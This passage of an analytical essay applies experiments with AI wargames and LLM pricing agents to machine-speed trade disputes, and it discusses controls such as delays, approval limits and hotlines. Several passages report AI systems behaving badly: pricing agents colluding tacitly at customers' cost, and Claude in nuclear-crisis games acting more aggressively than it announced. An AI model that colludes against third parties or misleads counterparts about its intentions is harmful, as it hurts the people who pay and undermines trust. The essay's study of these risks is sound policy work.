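The wording of instructions also affects how much AI models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games about the dispute over Greenland, in the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level.

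Solopova and colleagues provide the main evidence on economic moves. In their simulated crises, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the students preferred closer economic alignment with other countries. All six models escalated in the second round, and their economic measures were not significantly harsher or milder than their security and political ones, so models may plan to escalate in trade as readily as in other areas. But each model planned both rounds at once, so the experiment does not show AI planners provoking each other.

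### From nuclear crises to tariffs

Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, and most ended in a knockout. In a trade war both sides can lose, and peace brings both income every month, so a planner that maximises national income has a reason to stop fighting, which Payne's leaders lacked. Chupilkin's players could not punish or forgive an attack, because an attack ended the game, whereas a government can retaliate against a tariff and later stop retaliating. How often war broke out in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how often trade wars would.

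The models' sensitivity to deadlines, wording and the chance to talk is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how they interpret a situation, whatever the weapons. A trade ministry could test this fairly easily by giving its planner the same tariff dispute with and without a deadline and comparing the advice.

### Why pricing algorithms hold back

Experiments with pricing algorithms resemble trade more closely. Sellers meet repeatedly, can reverse their moves, and get feedback on their earnings. In many of these experiments, the algorithms learn to compete less aggressively.

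*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms compete, the price is 1.33 and each earns about 0.08 a round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, which is 0.14 more than if it had kept its price at 2.05. But if the others respond by competing from then on, it earns 0.12 less in every later round, so after two of those rounds it has lost more than it gained from the price cut.

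A firm that remembers the last round and expects many more can therefore keep its price high out of self-interest. Two governments could keep their tariffs low for the same reason, but they might also end up retaliating forever. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains the folk theorem, which holds that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself. Which outcome the players reach depends on how they learn and what they expect of one another.

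In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple reinforcement learners raised prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes later work by Fish and colleagues, who found that language models quickly did the same without any instruction to collude.

Lee tested cheap versions of four models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each mix of models. When the same model ran all four firms, Claude's firms captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, Gemini's 72% and DeepSeek's 24%. GPT's firms captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and drove customers away. Whether two AI planners would restrain themselves may therefore depend greatly on which models they use.

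Lee also cites evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Brown and MacKay found that faster pricing by some sellers raises prices for all of them. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows a faster one will respond at once.

Speed could have the same calming effect in trade. If a rival can answer a tariff within the hour, the state that imposes it has almost no time to benefit. This is a serious argument against assuming that faster planners must be more dangerous. The argument is strongest when each side can see what the other has done. A government that sees only a fall in shipments may not know whether an embargo or bad weather caused it, and a planner that punishes every suspicious fall will sometimes punish an innocent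 rival.

### Fragile restraint, and who pays for it

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers charging high prices would punish one that cheated, since high prices alone do not show this. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next round.

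Of nine language models that had no special training for the task, only one punished price cuts. The others mostly followed rules of thumb that depended little on what the rival did. Their restraint would last only until someone tried to exploit it. A government could similarly mistake years of low tariffs for a sign that a foreign planner was keeping to a bargain, when the planner had never tested any other policy.

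Restraint between two players can also harm others, as when sellers stop competing and their customers pay more. Suppose a small country sells ore to two large ones, each willing to pay up to 100 per unit. If they compete, the price should approach 100. If both countries' AI planners learn that a higher bid only provokes another, they may settle at 60, and the small country loses 40 on every unit even though nobody made an agreement. In TradeWar, too, an importer's deal with one supplier reduced the other suppliers' shares.

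The players may also share the benefits unevenly. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest opening price, and its rivals profited by charging a few cents less, so Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A state that leads the way in keeping tariffs low might likewise help its rivals more than itself.

### When rivals use the same model

Two rival ministries might build their planners on the same model or similar ones. Each could then ask its own planner what it would do in the rival's position. The answer might be a good prediction, at least if both planners had the same goals and information.

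Models seem to assume that their opponents are like them. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 kept predicting that its opponents would show restraint. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control when it was deliberate. This assumption would be less of a handicap against another copy of GPT-5.2.

However, copies of the same model do not always keep the peace with each other. Payne also had each model play itself once. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude fought to a knockout in seven turns. These were single games in different scenarios, so they are weak evidence about either model.

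Similar models may also make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical case, each planner has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its rival will give in.

| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Only one wrong | 32% | 0% |
| Neither wrong | 64% | 80% |

If one mistaken planner is enough to start a trade war, using the same model on both sides lowers the risk from 36% to 20%. But if a planner that judges the situation correctly can defuse the dispute, both must be mistaken for a trade war to start, and using the same model raises the risk from 4% to 20%. Solopova and colleagues found that six models from different companies agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, so even rivals that use different companies' models may share some blind spots.

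Only some differences between players weaken restraint. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far two sellers' prices rose above the competitive level. Most of the sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies of the model | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller version, both patient | 21% |
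| One patient, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One with much less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one simple reinforcement learner that keeps adapting | 8% |

A gap in model size made almost no difference, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. That suggests a state with a somewhat better model could still reach a stable understanding with its rival. A difference in patience may be more of a problem, for example if one government faces an election within months and the other does not. Unequal information could be just as harmful, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

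### One dispute at two speeds

A made-up dispute shows what speed could change. Countries A and B both charge a 10% tariff. A storm closes a port in B, magnet shipments to A fall, and A suspects a secret embargo. At human speed, A's officials need eight days to impose a tariff. At machine speed, both governments let their planners change tariffs without approval, and the planners take turns moving once an hour, which is within the range Mazarr expects. As long as shipments stay low, A's planner raises its tariff by 2 percentage points each time it moves. B's planner matches every increase.

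| Time | Human speed | Machine speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Shipments fall | Shipments fall |
| Hour 1 | Officials start asking questions | A raises its tariff to 12% |
| Hour 2 | No change | B raises its tariff to 12% |
| Day 1 | Officials draft a tariff | After 24 moves, both tariffs are 34% |
| Day 3 | B publishes a report on the storm, and A drops the idea | After 72 moves, both tariffs are 82%, and the report arrives |
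| Day 8 | The tariff would have taken effect | Both sides are still working out how to reverse the increases |

The officials avoid the trade war only because they are slow to respond. If the embargo had been real, B would have faced no response for a week.

Goods move at the same speed in both cases. A container ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific, so importers would have paid the 82% tariff on very little cargo by day three. If the planners lowered tariffs as fast as they had raised them, the rate could be back at 10% by day six. The lasting damage would come from people's reactions. Importers might already have cancelled orders, share prices might have fallen, and ministers might have promised on television not to back down.

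The planners also might not lower the tariffs. In Payne's games, models chose to return to the starting position in only 6.9% of their moves. Those models were trying to win a nuclear crisis, not raise national income, but a government would still want to test whether its planner can end a dispute as well as win one.

### What it costs to slow down alone

A government can slow its own planner without waiting for a treaty, most simply by requiring a minimum delay. If A made its planner wait three days before raising any tariff, A would learn about the storm in time to cancel the increase, and B would have no increase to match.

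Delaying retaliation weakens deterrence. In Lee's market, a firm that undercuts the others gains 0.14 in the round before they respond. If they always waited one more round, it would gain 0.28, and they would have to punish it for three rounds instead of two to make the cut unprofitable. A state that alone delays its retaliation invites rivals to make the same calculation. It could compensate by announcing in advance that longer delays will mean higher tariffs, or by applying the tariffs from the date of the offence.

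A government can also limit the delay to moves that make a dispute worse. It has little reason to wait before lowering a tariff. It may have to exempt some defensive moves too, such as buying emergency stocks before they run out.

If A required human approval, its officials would have to make 12 decisions a day at the pace in the table, including at night, with an hour for each. If they worked only eight hours, B's planner could act unopposed for the other 16. Officials under this pressure might also start approving whatever their own planner suggested, which is the surrender Mazarr worries about.

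Ministers could instead approve a limit in advance, such as letting A's planner raise tariffs by no more than 10 points before a minister has to review the dispute. A's planner would then reach 20% in the ninth hour and stop. B's planner only matches A's tariffs, so it would stop an hour later. The limit would hurt A only if B kept raising tariffs, and then only until the minister made a decision.

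Human involvement does not always calm a dispute. Alnajar reports that another contributor to the collection, Jacquelyn Schneider, argues from experiments and war games that fear is much less likely to lead to a pre-emptive attack than anger or overconfidence. Ministers can be angry and overconfident, so requiring their approval may do more to catch misread shipping data than to calm a dispute.

Direct contact between governments would have been the easiest remedy in the example. A telephone call on the first day could have revealed the storm, and B could have sent photographs of the port. But a state cannot create a working channel alone. If it always calls before it responds, a hostile rival can keep it talking while buying up a mine's output. Calling also gives away information, since a question about magnets shows that the state is worried about them. A could reduce both risks by waiting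 no more than a day for an answer and asking about port delays in general.

Messages between the planners are less trustworthy. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which made it seem reliable. When it chose a mid-level action, that action was more aggressive than its announcement 70% of the time. Its opponents could look up this record but did not adapt to it. It is harder to mislead an opponent with evidence it can check, such as a photograph or a customs record.

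A government could also instruct its planner to be restrained, as in the Greenland games. This is easy to do but could put the government at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2's opponents learned from its behaviour that they could escalate safely, so keeping its instructions secret would not have protected it.

A middle course is to match a rival's moves but never exceed them. If A's planner had followed this rule after its first tariff, the dispute over the storm would have stopped at 12% in the second hour. Tran and Yu's experiments suggest that matching also gives some protection against exploitation. They trained a small language model against a rival that undercut it, and it learned to copy the cuts. When two copies of the trained model faced each other, a seller that cut its price by 20% lost money, but cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A state that only matches its rival may therefore have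 to tolerate repeated small provocations.
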